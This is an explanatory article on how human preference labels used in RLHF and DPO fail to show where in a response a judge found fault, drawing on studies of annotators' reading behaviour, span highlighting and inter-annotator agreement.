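# Where in a response human judges locate the fault when they prefer one output over another

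## What a preference label says, and what it leaves out

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons. A person, called a judge or annotator, reads a prompt and two responses, then records which response is better. This record is a preference label. Developers collect many of these labels and use them to make a model more likely to write the kind of text that people choose. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They developed its modern form around 2017 for control tasks and extended it to language models over the next few years.

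A preference label applies to the whole response. The response may contain twenty good sentences and one bad one, and the label doesn't mark which sentence decided the choice. Locating the fault the judge found therefore requires other evidence. This also matters for training, because a training procedure has to distribute credit or blame across the text, whether or not there is information about where it belongs.

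### One label, several possible faults

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how cooking pasta in the mountains differs from cooking it at sea level, and two answers come back.

- Answer A: "Cooking times depend on many things, so it is hard to give a general rule. Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, because the air pressure is lower. So the pasta will need longer than at sea level."
- Answer B: "Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, because the air pressure is lower. At 3,000 metres it boils at about 90 °C instead of 100 °C. So the pasta will be done sooner than at sea level."

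Answer A hedges in its first sentence before answering, but it ends correctly. Answer B gets to the point immediately. Its only error is the word "sooner" in the last sentence, since cooler water cooks pasta more slowly.

A preference label records which response the judge picked, but not why. A judge who picks A may have caught the error in B. But a judge who doesn't know which way the effect goes may also pick A, because its tone is cautious or because the figures in B seem fussy. A judge who picks B may have been irritated by A's hedge, or may have stopped reading after two sentences. The judge may also have read every word and believed that pasta cooks faster at altitude, in which case the wrong sentence counted in B's favour.

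A preferred response can still have faults. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense. Some interfaces ask judges for more than a choice. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but the developers reduced the ratings to a binary signal before training on them. Keeping the full scale would have preserved how strongly judges preferred a response, but not where they saw faults in either one.

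Real responses also tend to have more faults than the pasta answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to choose between two long answers and to highlight what they liked and disliked in each. The annotators highlighted an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response. Each pair therefore had more than nine on average, but the preference label records only which answer the annotator chose.

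### From the label to a reward

The traditional way to use these labels is to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The link between that number and the judge's choice is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r is the reward of each response and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer A has a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that a judge prefers A is about 0.69. Rewards of 5.2 and 4.4 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices probable. The penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the judge's choice. In this example, it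 is about 0.37 if the judge chose A and 1.17 if the judge chose B.

According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course based on the textbook, a reward model compresses many things into one number, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's psychology and the effects of the interface. To see how this affects locating a fault, suppose each sentence adds its own amount to the total. The amounts below are invented.

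| | A: hedge | A: air pressure | A: "longer" | Total A | B: air pressure | B: 90 °C | B: "sooner" | Total B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who caught the error | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Judge who likes caution and dislikes figures | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The two judges disagree about nearly everything, and the formula predicts the same choices from both.

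A large set of labels helps narrow down where the fault lies. If hedges sometimes come with right endings and sometimes with wrong ones, a reward model can separate the effects of the two, but it can't if they always occur together. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that some ambiguity remains however much data there is. They write the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate reward for every token, which is the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. The predicted choice depends on the sum of those rewards, and moving half a point from one token to whichever token comes next leaves every sum unchanged. Both sets of rewards therefore predict the same preferences, and they also have the same optimal model. This ambiguity is harmless for training, but it is an obstacle to using the rewards to locate a fault.

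Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of a response are responsible for its overall rating. In classical RLHF, the reward model assigns a score only at the last token, and the reinforcement learning algorithm has to determine which earlier tokens were responsible for it.

### What happens to the good sentences in a rejected answer

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward, and their method, DPO, trains directly on preference pairs. For one prompt x, with chosen response y<sub>w</sub> and rejected response y<sub>l</sub>, the quantity that training minimises is

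$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \, [h(y_w) - h(y_l)] \right), \quad \text{where } h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before preference training. The constant β controls how far π<sub>θ</sub> can drift from π<sub>ref</sub>. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward of a response defined as β times h(y), the log of the ratio of the response's probability under π<sub>θ</sub> to its probability under π<sub>ref</sub>.

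A language model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of a response is a product over its tokens and the log-ratio is a sum:

$$h(y) = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{\lt t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{\lt t})}$$

Every token enters this sum with the same weight. A training step raises the log-probability of the whole chosen response and lowers that of the whole rejected one. It scales both updates by a factor that is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The factor is set for the pair as a whole, so it is the same for a disastrous token as for a harmless one. At the start of training, it is 0.5 for every pair.

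If the judge chose A, the training step makes "sooner" less likely at the end of B, as it should. But it also makes B's correct explanation of air pressure and its correct boiling point at 3,000 metres less likely, and it makes A's hedge more likely, whether the judge liked the hedge or only tolerated it.

Training may change the probability of the sentence about air pressure even though both answers contain it. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the gradient and finds that the updates to shared text cancel exactly only before the first token where the two responses differ. After that point the same words follow different words, so the updates need not cancel. The pasta answers differ from their first word, so nothing in them is sure to cancel. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) describes the result as conflicting signals, which push the probability of the same token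 up and down at once. Taken at face value, these signals teach the model to state the fact about air pressure after a hedge rather than open with it, though the judge may not have wanted that at all.

A small minority of a response's tokens can determine whether it is correct. Fodeh and colleagues worked on extracting structured records from text, a task where the scoring rules specify which tokens these are. Those tokens made up about 20 percent of the output for a set of patient messages and 13 percent for a set of scientific texts.

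At ordinary settings, the uniform penalty seems to do only modest damage. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 209,000 preference pairs and reduced the penalty on rejected tokens whose suppression would work against the chosen responses. They estimated this by comparing the parameter changes that each rejected token and the chosen text would produce. Their formula gives rejected tokens weights from about 0.27 to 0.73, whereas standard DPO gives every token a weight of 1. The weighted version scored 0.97 points higher than standard DPO on average across 11 benchmarks. The difference was much larger when they lowered β, which let the model drift further from its reference. Standard DPO then got sharply worse, while the weighted version kept improving. No judge supplied these weights, so they estimate which tokens are harmful to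 penalize and don't show where a person found fault.

Some evidence suggests that whole-response labels can teach a model where errors are. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a model they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts and gave it a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They then changed the offered salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The token rewards shifted at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. This is a qualitative illustration with planted errors, and the researchers say larger studies are needed. *Se-DPO* (2026) notes that a high token reward may reflect a preference the model has learned at that position, or just the reference model's uncertainty about what came next.

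### Four things that "where the fault is" can mean

The phrase covers four different facts, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

- What the judge read. Judges can skim, skip or stop early. Reading records, such as eye movements or scrolling, bear on this.
- What caused the choice. A passage caused the choice if the judge would have chosen differently without it. The best evidence is an experiment: change that passage alone, show the new pair to comparable judges and see whether the share choosing each answer moves. An experiment like this gives an average over judges, and it rarely settles why one particular person chose as they did.
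- What the judge points to when asked. Highlighted passages and written reasons are direct evidence of this. They are only indirect evidence of the cause, since a person can give a sincere and sensible reason that played no part in the decision.
- Where the error actually is. This is a fact about the text, and it would hold if no judge had ever seen it. Experts can establish it, as can a reference answer or, for code, a test. For reasoning there are first-error labels, which mark the earliest wrong step.

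One judge's comparison of the pasta answers could involve four different locations. She reads both openings and skims the rest, then picks B because A's hedge put her off. When asked to mark what was wrong with A, she rereads it in full and highlights the last sentence because it seems unsupported to her. The only factual error in either answer is at the end of B, in a sentence she skimmed.

A sentence that a judge never read can affect the choice only through its appearance, for instance by making the answer longer. But a judge can also read a sentence carefully and give it no weight, so the fact that a judge read it doesn't show that it influenced the choice. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) say that a judge has to find the corresponding sentences in the two responses, form a preference about each difference, and combine these preferences into one choice. They add that people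 may read carelessly, forget what they read or fail to compare all the pieces. Their account describes what the task requires, which may differ from how judges actually work.

### Units of feedback, and how far judges agree

The granularity of feedback is the size of the unit it applies to. The largest common unit is the whole response. Below that come the sentence and, for worked solutions, the step. Process supervision gives feedback on every step, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. A span is a continuous stretch of text that a judge marks, from one word to several sentences. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines a span annotation by its start, its end, a category such as "contradictory", and optionally a reason. The smallest unit is the token. Some papers use these terms differently. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a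 survey of credit assignment, calls a single reasoning step a "segment" and uses "step" for a complete response or a cycle of tool use. Lambert calls fine-grained feedback a richer signal that is harder to collect and that developers do not often use extensively.

Before anyone trusts a mark on a text as the location of a fault, it helps to know whether a second judge would have put the mark in the same place. For choices between two responses the usual measure is kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

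$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases where the judges agree and P<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. If two judges agree on 75 pairs out of 100, and each picks the left-hand response half the time, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. CH-Wang and colleagues measured 0.47 for the choice between two responses, using a version of kappa for more than two judges. If the choices split evenly, two of their annotators agreed a little under three-quarters of the time.

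Krippendorff's alpha has the same endpoints, but it works with any number of judges, allows missing ratings, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Researchers commonly require an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports that agreement on quality scores was well below 0.667 for a standard set of translations in which annotators had marked each error with a category and a severity.

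Kappa requires a fixed list of items for both judges to label, as Kasner and colleagues explain, so it doesn't suit free-form highlighting, where judges differ in how many spans they mark and where. The usual substitute is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the first judge's marking that the second also marked and the share of the second's that the first also marked. Suppose one judge of the pasta answers highlights the whole last sentence of B, which is 51 characters long, and another highlights only "sooner", which is 6. All of the second judge's marking lies inside the first's, a share of 1, but only 6/51 of the first judge's marking has a match, so their F1 is 0.21. If any overlap counts as a match, their F1 is 1. On the translation data, the human annotators reached an F1 of 0.51 when any overlap counted and 0.43 when measured by characters. F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement,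 so these figures are not comparable with a kappa of 0.47.

Low agreement on spans also has more than one explanation. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators agreed moderately on which response was better, but their agreement on exact spans and the reasons attached to them was negligible. The instructions did not ask them to mark every good and bad passage, so an annotator who left a passage unmarked may have disagreed with someone else's mark on it, or may have agreed but already had enough complaints.

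## Reading records: which parts judges look at before they choose

Reading records are software logs of where a judge's eyes or mouse went while she was deciding. Unlike marks on a text, they don't depend on what she chooses to mark. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) collected such records for preference labels in a dataset called PreferRead. They found that judges skip the ends of responses more than the beginnings. Other researchers have used eye trackers and webcams, and their results partly conflict with this one.

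### How a mouse can stand in for the eyes

A reader's eyes move in jumps and take in text during pauses called fixations. Precise eye trackers usually need a laboratory, so de Langis and colleagues used a cheaper method that Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*. The text is blurred except for a small region around the tip of the mouse, so people have to move the mouse along the words to read them.

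Wilcox and colleagues found that the resulting reading times correlated well with eye-tracking data for the same texts. They also found that people mix two strategies, sometimes stopping on individual words, much as the eyes do, and sometimes sweeping steadily across the text and slowing down where it is difficult.

For PreferRead, de Langis and colleagues logged when the mouse entered and left each character, then added up the times for each word. They discarded visits shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the mouse was probably just passing over, and visits longer than four seconds, when the reader was probably distracted. The lower limit could misclassify fast readers. At 160 milliseconds per word, a judge reads 375 words a minute, and the records would omit most of a closing paragraph read faster than that.

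### What judges skipped and what they read again

The texts were 1,000 response pairs from the "helpful" part of Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, a widely used set of human comparisons from 2022. Three judges read each pair, and each of the 300 judges read ten pairs. The instructions told them to read both responses carefully and decide which was more helpful, and let them re-read any part.

In de Langis and colleagues' study, judges rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response, apart from the speaker label, but skipped more as the response went on. This pattern was stronger in the responses they rejected, where they skipped an average of 21.71 words, compared with 15.63 in the responses they chose. The researchers conjecture that judges often recognise the weaker response early and then stop reading it.

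The gap of about six words is small for responses that averaged around 136 words. It is an average, and very different habits could produce it. Every judge might skim a few more words of the response she dislikes, or one judge in ten might abandon the last sixty words. A judge would probably still see a late error in the first case but miss it in the second. The skipped-word count seems to use a stricter test than the 160-millisecond rule. By that rule, judges covered only 55 percent of the words, which would leave about 60 uncovered in a response of average length.

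Judges reread at least one section in 54 percent of trials. De Langis and colleagues counted a section as reread only if the judge had left it for another and spent at least a second there. Judges reread the response they ended up choosing in 38.4 percent of cases, the prompt in 26.1 percent and the rejected response in 25.4 percent. Among judges who reread anything, 74 percent returned to the chosen response last.

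De Langis and colleagues suggest that this last visit is a final check, but people may also just look at what they are about to pick. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people over 1,800 choices between two AI-generated images. People divided their gaze evenly at first, then shifted it towards the image they chose in the last second or so before the key press, when that image's share reached about 80 percent. The shift looked much the same whether they were confident or not. A late return to the chosen response is therefore weak evidence that the judge was checking anything in it.

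Judges who read more didn't agree more. Word coverage averaged 0.58 among pairs of judges who made the same choice and 0.57 among pairs who made different ones, a difference well within chance. Agreement was low overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. Judges who agreed re-read more, while those who disagreed switched more often between the two responses and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315.

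The words that judges dwelt on are more relevant to locating a fault. De Langis and colleagues took all the words that either of two judges had focused on and calculated the share that both had focused on. It was only 16 percent for judges who agreed and 13 percent for judges who didn't, and the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Some of the mismatch must be noise from the mouse. Still, two judges can apparently reach the same choice after focusing on largely different words.

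### How far PreferRead generalises

De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the pairs, and many current chatbot answers are several times longer than the ones they kept. The responses also come from early models, whose faults can be glaring. In one pair about flavourings for beef patties, a response turns to the use of mayonnaise as a weapon. A judge can dismiss some answers like that after reading one sentence, but not when both answers are fluent and the error is a wrong figure.

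The judges were crowd workers who received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, however long they took, so they could save time by skipping paragraphs without losing pay. Professional annotators who are audited and paid by the hour might read further, but nobody has published comparable records for them.

The interface is unnatural too. Blurring prevents a judge from glancing ahead to see whether the last paragraph contains anything new. In a pilot, some participants complained that the mouse slowed them down, and slower reading makes skipping more tempting. Earlier psychology experiments with the method had used only one or two sentences at a time.

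Annotators skip some text in any task, whatever the interface. *ZuCo 2.0* (2019) compares eye movements during normal reading with eye movements when people read sentences to decide whether they contained a particular relation. People read faster and with fewer fixations when looking for the relation, since they could stop processing words once they had what the task required. Choosing the better of two responses is a broader task, but judges can also stop reading once they have enough to decide.

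### Eye tracking on ordinary text

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded people reading unblurred chatbot answers. The 59 crowd workers picked topics they wanted to learn about, asked at least three questions on each, and judged the answers. In 695 cases they compared two answers side by side. Software estimated their gaze from a webcam and logged the mouse about ten times a second.

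Judges concentrated on the early part of medium and long answers. On short answers, a large share of their attention went to the end, because they got there quickly and then went back over what they had read. Individual judges varied a lot. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and turned back, and some barely read the answer at all. Chang and colleagues removed workers who had viewed too small a share of the characters, so their data probably understate skipping.

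Screen layout also affected how people read. With medium-length answers, they concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but on the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines in the left-hand one. They also read the left-hand answer faster. Part of what looks like a preference for certain passages may therefore come from where the interface puts them.

Chang and colleagues randomly told the models to answer in bullet points, to check whether structure changes how people read. Knowing whether the prompt had asked for bullet points didn't help predict which answer a person preferred, so they dropped that variable from their predictor. This result is about choices rather than gaze, so it leaves open whether a bulleted list draws judges further down the page.

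How far a person read did help predict their choice. Reward models that used only the text predicted it about 55 percent of the time, barely above chance. A classifier that also used mouse and gaze features reached 64 percent, and people were more likely to prefer an answer the further into it they had read. This fits PreferRead, where people skipped more of the rejected responses. Mouse data was more useful than gaze data, mainly on long answers, where people have to scroll. On short answers the mouse followed the eyes only weakly, so an ordinary mouse log, unlike one from a blurred screen, can't be used to tell which sentence someone was reading.

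They then used the predicted choices to train eight small models with DPO. Training on labels predicted with the mouse features but without the gaze features improved answers by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.11 for training on the workers' own choices. The comparison isn't quite fair to the workers' choices, because that training lacked the confidence levels used in the other runs. The labels still applied to whole responses, so the reading data helped predict which answer people preferred but didn't assign credit to any part of it.

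### Do people read rejected responses less, or more?

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, found a result that seems to contradict the others. They used a laboratory eye tracker to record 24 people as they judged pairs of responses from a public dataset. Participants spent more time per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones and fixated on each word more often. The effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

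Much of the conflict may come from what "rejected" means. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the original dataset's labels, which come from other volunteers' rankings and matched the choices of the study's participants in only 58 percent of trials. Their result is mostly about how people read responses that someone else had ranked low. They also ran the responses through a model that predicts reading times from text alone, trained on records of people reading without comparing responses. It too predicted longer reading times per word for the rejected responses, though the difference was smaller. Some of the effect therefore probably comes from the wording itself and would appear even if nobody were judging.

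The procedures also differ. In the study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, responses averaged only 58 words and appeared one at a time. Participants had to rate each one before they saw the next, so they had a reason to keep reading a bad one. In PreferRead, both responses appeared together, and a judge could stop reading one and turn to the other at any time. The measures are also compatible, since a judge can spend a long time on each word of a clumsy response and still stop before the end.

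In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 38 students read pairs of texts, one after the other. The texts averaged 65 words and were short enough to fit on one screen. Texts that drew more backward eye movements were more likely to be the ones preferred in the benchmark they came from, which resembles the re-reading of chosen responses in PreferRead. Texts with longer total fixation time were less likely to be preferred, as in the data of Lopez-Cardona and colleagues. The benchmark's labels matched the readers' own preferences 80 percent of the time, so they are a better guide to the readers' views here.

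Neither Lopez-Cardona and colleagues nor He and colleagues report where in a response people looked. The evidence that judges neglect endings therefore comes from PreferRead and from Chang and colleagues' results for longer answers. For short answers, Chang and colleagues found the opposite.

### From "not read" to "did not count"

The wording of a passage can't have swayed a judge who never read it, but she may have read words that the record shows no fixation on. In the study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, participants didn't fixate on about half of all words. This is normal in reading, because people can guess many words or see them without looking directly at them.

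When a judge spends a long time on a passage, the reading record doesn't show whether the passage counted for or against the response. One judge in PreferRead spent the most time on a strange claim about mayonnaise as a weapon, then chose the response that contained it.

It is also unclear whether the preference or the skipping came first. A judge may stop reading a response because she has already rejected it, or she may lose interest for some other reason and then favour the response she has read more of. Both would produce more skipping in rejected responses, and neither PreferRead nor the webcam data can separate them.

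Suppose the judge does stop for a reason. If the pasta answer had opened by claiming that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, she could reject it there and lose little by skipping the rest. But the one wrong word in Answer B, "sooner", comes near the end, so a judge who is satisfied after two sentences and stops will never reach it. The ending plays no part in her choice in either case, but reading it would have changed her mind only in the second.

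The harmless explanation fits the skipping in rejected responses fairly well, but the skipping in chosen responses is harder to explain that way. Judges skipped an average of almost 16 words in chosen responses. Some had surely already found a decisive fault in the other response, but others may just have decided they had read enough. Missed errors also do the most damage to training when they are in chosen responses, because DPO raises the probability of the whole response, including the unread part. How often this happens depends on how often errors come late in a response.

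De Langis and colleagues found that judges who agree cover as much of the text as judges who disagree, and they take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of labels. This is weak evidence, because two judges who both skip the last paragraph will agree about a response whose only error is there, and their agreement will make the labels look reliable.

### An experiment that could separate the two

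Researchers could write four versions of the same response: one with no error, one with an error near the start, one with an error near the end, and one with both errors. Judges would compare each version with the same rival response. Half the judges would read as they liked, and the other half would have to reveal every sentence before choosing. The figures below are invented, and show how many judges out of 100 choose the response over its rival.

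| Version of the response | Judges read freely | Judges must reveal every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 60 | 60 |
| Late error only | 57 | 40 |
| Early error only | 30 | 30 |
| Early and late error | 30 | 28 |

With these results, a response with only a late error would lose 20 votes when judges have to uncover the error and 3 when they don't, so skipping would make judges miss a fault they care about. When there is an early error as well, forcing judges to read on changes just 2 votes, so those who stopped early had already found what they needed. If the late error instead lost the response 3 votes in both columns, judges would be failing to notice it or would not mind it, and making them read further wouldn't help. The reading records would also help check why judges stop. If they stop because they have found a fault, they should leave the versions with an early error sooner than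 the clean one.

A judge can uncover a sentence without taking it in, so the experiment also needs a test of what judges remember. Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *TraceMind* for a different task, in which 62 people wrote announcements and similar posts with a chatbot's help. After each person finished, software split the text into single pieces of information and asked a multiple-choice question about each suitable one. This gave 1,187 records of whether someone could recognise a particular statement, each paired with their mouse and keyboard activity on it. Mei and colleagues could predict recognition fairly well from that activity, but the best evidence came from sustained activity such as revisiting and revising, not from any single signal.

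De Langis and colleagues propose asking judges comprehension questions about the later parts of responses to encourage them to finish reading. In an experiment on skipping, researchers would have to ask these questions without warning after the choice, and probably only once per judge, because anyone who expects a question about the last paragraph will read it.

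## Marked spans: what judges point to when asked to show the fault

Reading records show where judges looked, but not what they thought was wrong there. Researchers can find that out by asking judges to highlight the faults. CH-Wang and colleagues had people do this before choosing between two responses, so their data contain both the marks and the preference label for each pair. Such marks are decent evidence of what bothered a judge. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of the response, because a judge may miss a fault or not bother to mark it.

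### Marking first, choosing second

CH-Wang and colleagues collected Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about them, such as a request for a staff training programme based on a customer's review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote two answers to each. In a pilot, three annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers turned these explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons to like a passage and 19 to dislike one.

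Four new annotators did the main task. They read the question, skimmed the source document, highlighted passages in both answers and ticked the reasons for each highlight. The instructions told them to highlight as much as another person would need to check the point quickly. They then answered questions about each answer as a whole, and finally picked the better one.

Marking faults before choosing could affect the result. A judge who has just marked seven faults in one answer and three in the other may choose differently from someone who only reads both. This order does prevent her from marking faults to justify a choice she has already recorded, though she may have made up her mind while reading.

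The annotators marked 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones in 277 answers, or 4.7 and 0.5 per answer. The answers may have been poor, or annotators may expect competent sentences and see no need to mark them. Either way, the marks are better evidence of why an answer lost than of why the other one won. The checklist also gives annotators reasons to like or dislike the same kind of passage. They could like the hedge in pasta Answer A because it "acknowledges a limitation or the uncertainty involved", or dislike it because it adds nothing useful.

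The length of the highlights is unclear. The paper reports about 115,000 highlighted words, which would be over 400 per answer and around 80 per highlight. Either the annotators highlighted whole paragraphs and covered most of each answer, or the count includes text they didn't highlight.

Marking took little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair with the full procedure and 419 seconds when they only had to choose. An extra 36 seconds is short for making about ten highlights and ticking nearly four reasons for each, so much of the marking probably replaced work that annotators would otherwise have done to choose. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that choosing is already slow because judges have to read two long answers carefully and form an opinion of them. Marking might add a larger share of time when answers are short, since there is less to read.

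### Do judges prefer the answer with fewer marked errors?

CH-Wang and colleagues don't report whether annotators usually chose the answer with fewer disliked passages. The HaluQuestQA dataset, by Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), has the kind of data needed to test this. It contains 698 questions, mostly from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, each with a highly rated human answer and an answer of similar length from GPT-4. People with a university background in the relevant field highlighted the errors in both answers, explained them and said which answer they preferred.

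These experts marked about 1,800 spans of five types: false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant material, missing information, and unhelpful examples or references. Both the human answers and GPT-4's scored well on accuracy and relevance, but worse on completeness and references. GPT-4 made up web links, for example. The length of the marked spans varied with the type of fault, with 13 percent of those for factual errors covering more than one sentence, compared with 36 percent of those for irrelevant material.

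The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81 percent of the time, but how well they agreed with each other varied greatly by field.

| Field | Share preferring GPT-4 | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 84% | 0.59 |
| Technology | 84% | 0.53 |
| History | 91% | 0.52 |
| Biology | 75% | 0.36 |
| Economics | 86% | 0.31 |
| Chemistry | 78% | 0.20 |
| Physics | 67% | 0.01 |

Agreement in physics was at chance level. Sachdeva and colleagues measured agreement on only about 15 percent of the questions, or roughly 15 per field, so a few different choices would change these figures a lot. GPT-4's lead was also smallest in physics, which may mean that the physicists were comparing responses closer in quality.

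GPT-4's answers got better overall scores than the human ones in every field, but this doesn't by itself show that experts prefer the answer with fewer errors, because the overall score includes the preference. Sachdeva and colleagues add up four error scores, each between 0 and 1, give an extra point to the preferred answer, and rescale the total to run from 0 to 1. Suppose two answers both score 0.8 on all four error measures. If rescaling means dividing by five, the preferred answer gets 4.2/5, or 0.84, and the other gets 3.2/5, or 0.64. To test the connection between errors and preference, someone would have to leave the preference out of the score and check, pair by pair, whether experts chose the answer with fewer marked errors.

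The experts' written reasons for their choices suggest that the connection would be loose. They often mentioned clarity, conciseness and ease of understanding, which none of the five error types covers.

### Why two judges mark different passages

The negligible agreement on exact spans in CH-Wang and colleagues' study has several possible causes. One is that marking a span takes two decisions. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that annotators decide both whether there is a span to mark and where it starts and ends.

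Judges also overlook many faults, and this alone can produce low overlap. Suppose every judge would accept every fault if someone pointed it out, but each has a 30 percent chance of marking any particular one. A second judge will then mark about 30 percent of what the first marked, and their F1 will be around 0.3, although they disagree about nothing. Ten such judges would together find about 97 percent of the faults.

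*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method called Scarecrow, in which trained crowd workers marked ten types of problem in paragraphs of news text written by people or by models up to GPT-3. Workers selected the smallest span that contained each problem. In pilots, most of the errors they marked were real, but each worker had only a low to moderate chance of finding any given error. The researchers therefore assigned ten workers to every paragraph and collected over 41,000 spans.

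They then compared each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine. For redundant text, at least one of the others had also marked 88 percent of what a worker marked, but the worker had marked only 35 percent of what the others had. For commonsense errors, the figures were 17 and 2 percent. Workers overlooking errors can't fully explain these lower figures, since usually none of the other nine marked the same passage as a commonsense error. Some may have marked it as a different type, which counted as a mismatch.

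People also differ in how readily they mark spans. Three annotators in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) averaged 3.1, 4.8 and 10.2 spans per text. Even if every span from the annotator who marked the fewest matched one from the annotator who marked the most, their span-level F1 would be only 0.46.

Showing judges each other's marks can help tell whether they overlooked a fault or disagree that it is one. *JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural and linguistic errors in long responses, includes this step. Two native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh marked each of 1,050 responses, and so did two language models. Each person then reviewed the other's marks, and both reviewed the models'. They accepted 64 to 87 percent of the other person's marks, depending on the country and language, and 84 to 93 percent of the models'. People had marked an average of 2.3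 errors per response in the first round, but the final dataset has about seven per response, all approved by the people who reviewed them.

This supports CH-Wang and colleagues' suggestion that annotators might endorse many marks they hadn't made. But it's easier to accept a marked error that comes with a plausible explanation than to find one, and some reviewers may have just gone along with the marks.

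Marks by careless judges can also be wrong. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short AI-written hotel descriptions by comparing them with longer source texts. Only 24 percent of the workers passed the attention checks, although the researchers had run three pilots and offered a bonus for passing. Experts at the company reviewed 60 of the marks and found no real error in 32 of them. The researchers suspect that workers marked true statements when they couldn't quickly find the supporting text. Such a mark is evidence only that the judge couldn't verify the passage. Overlap between two groups of workers was also low, with an F1 of about 0.28 to 0.34 when any overlap counted, but a low F1 can result either from judges missing different real errors or from judges marking errors that don't exist.

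### Errors that experts miss until someone asks about them

Judges are better at noticing some kinds of error than others. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied this with ten scientists and engineers. Each expert chose three papers they had written and asked a question-answering system twelve questions about them. In a two-hour session, they first commented freely on the answers as they read them, including what was wrong. They then went through the answers again with 34 questions based on error types the researchers had found in an earlier phase.

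In the free part, all ten experts noticed that the system had misinterpreted a paper. Eight each complained about wordiness, missing details and answers that missed the main point. But only one noticed a citation that was made up or had false details. With the inventory, eight did according to the paper's table, although its text lists only five. Most hadn't checked the citations until then, and one expert caught a false reference only because it got the expert's own name wrong.

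These people knew the source papers better than anyone, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they missed the false citations. They seem to have read the references without thinking to check them. A reading record might show that judges spent a long time on such a passage, even though they would mark nothing in it when asked to highlight faults.

The inventory always came second, so the experts may have found some of the extra errors because they looked again, rather than because of the questions. They also found the inventory tiring. The figures count how many experts noticed each type of error at least once, not the share of errors they caught. The system ran on Mixtral, an older open model, and newer models may make different mistakes.

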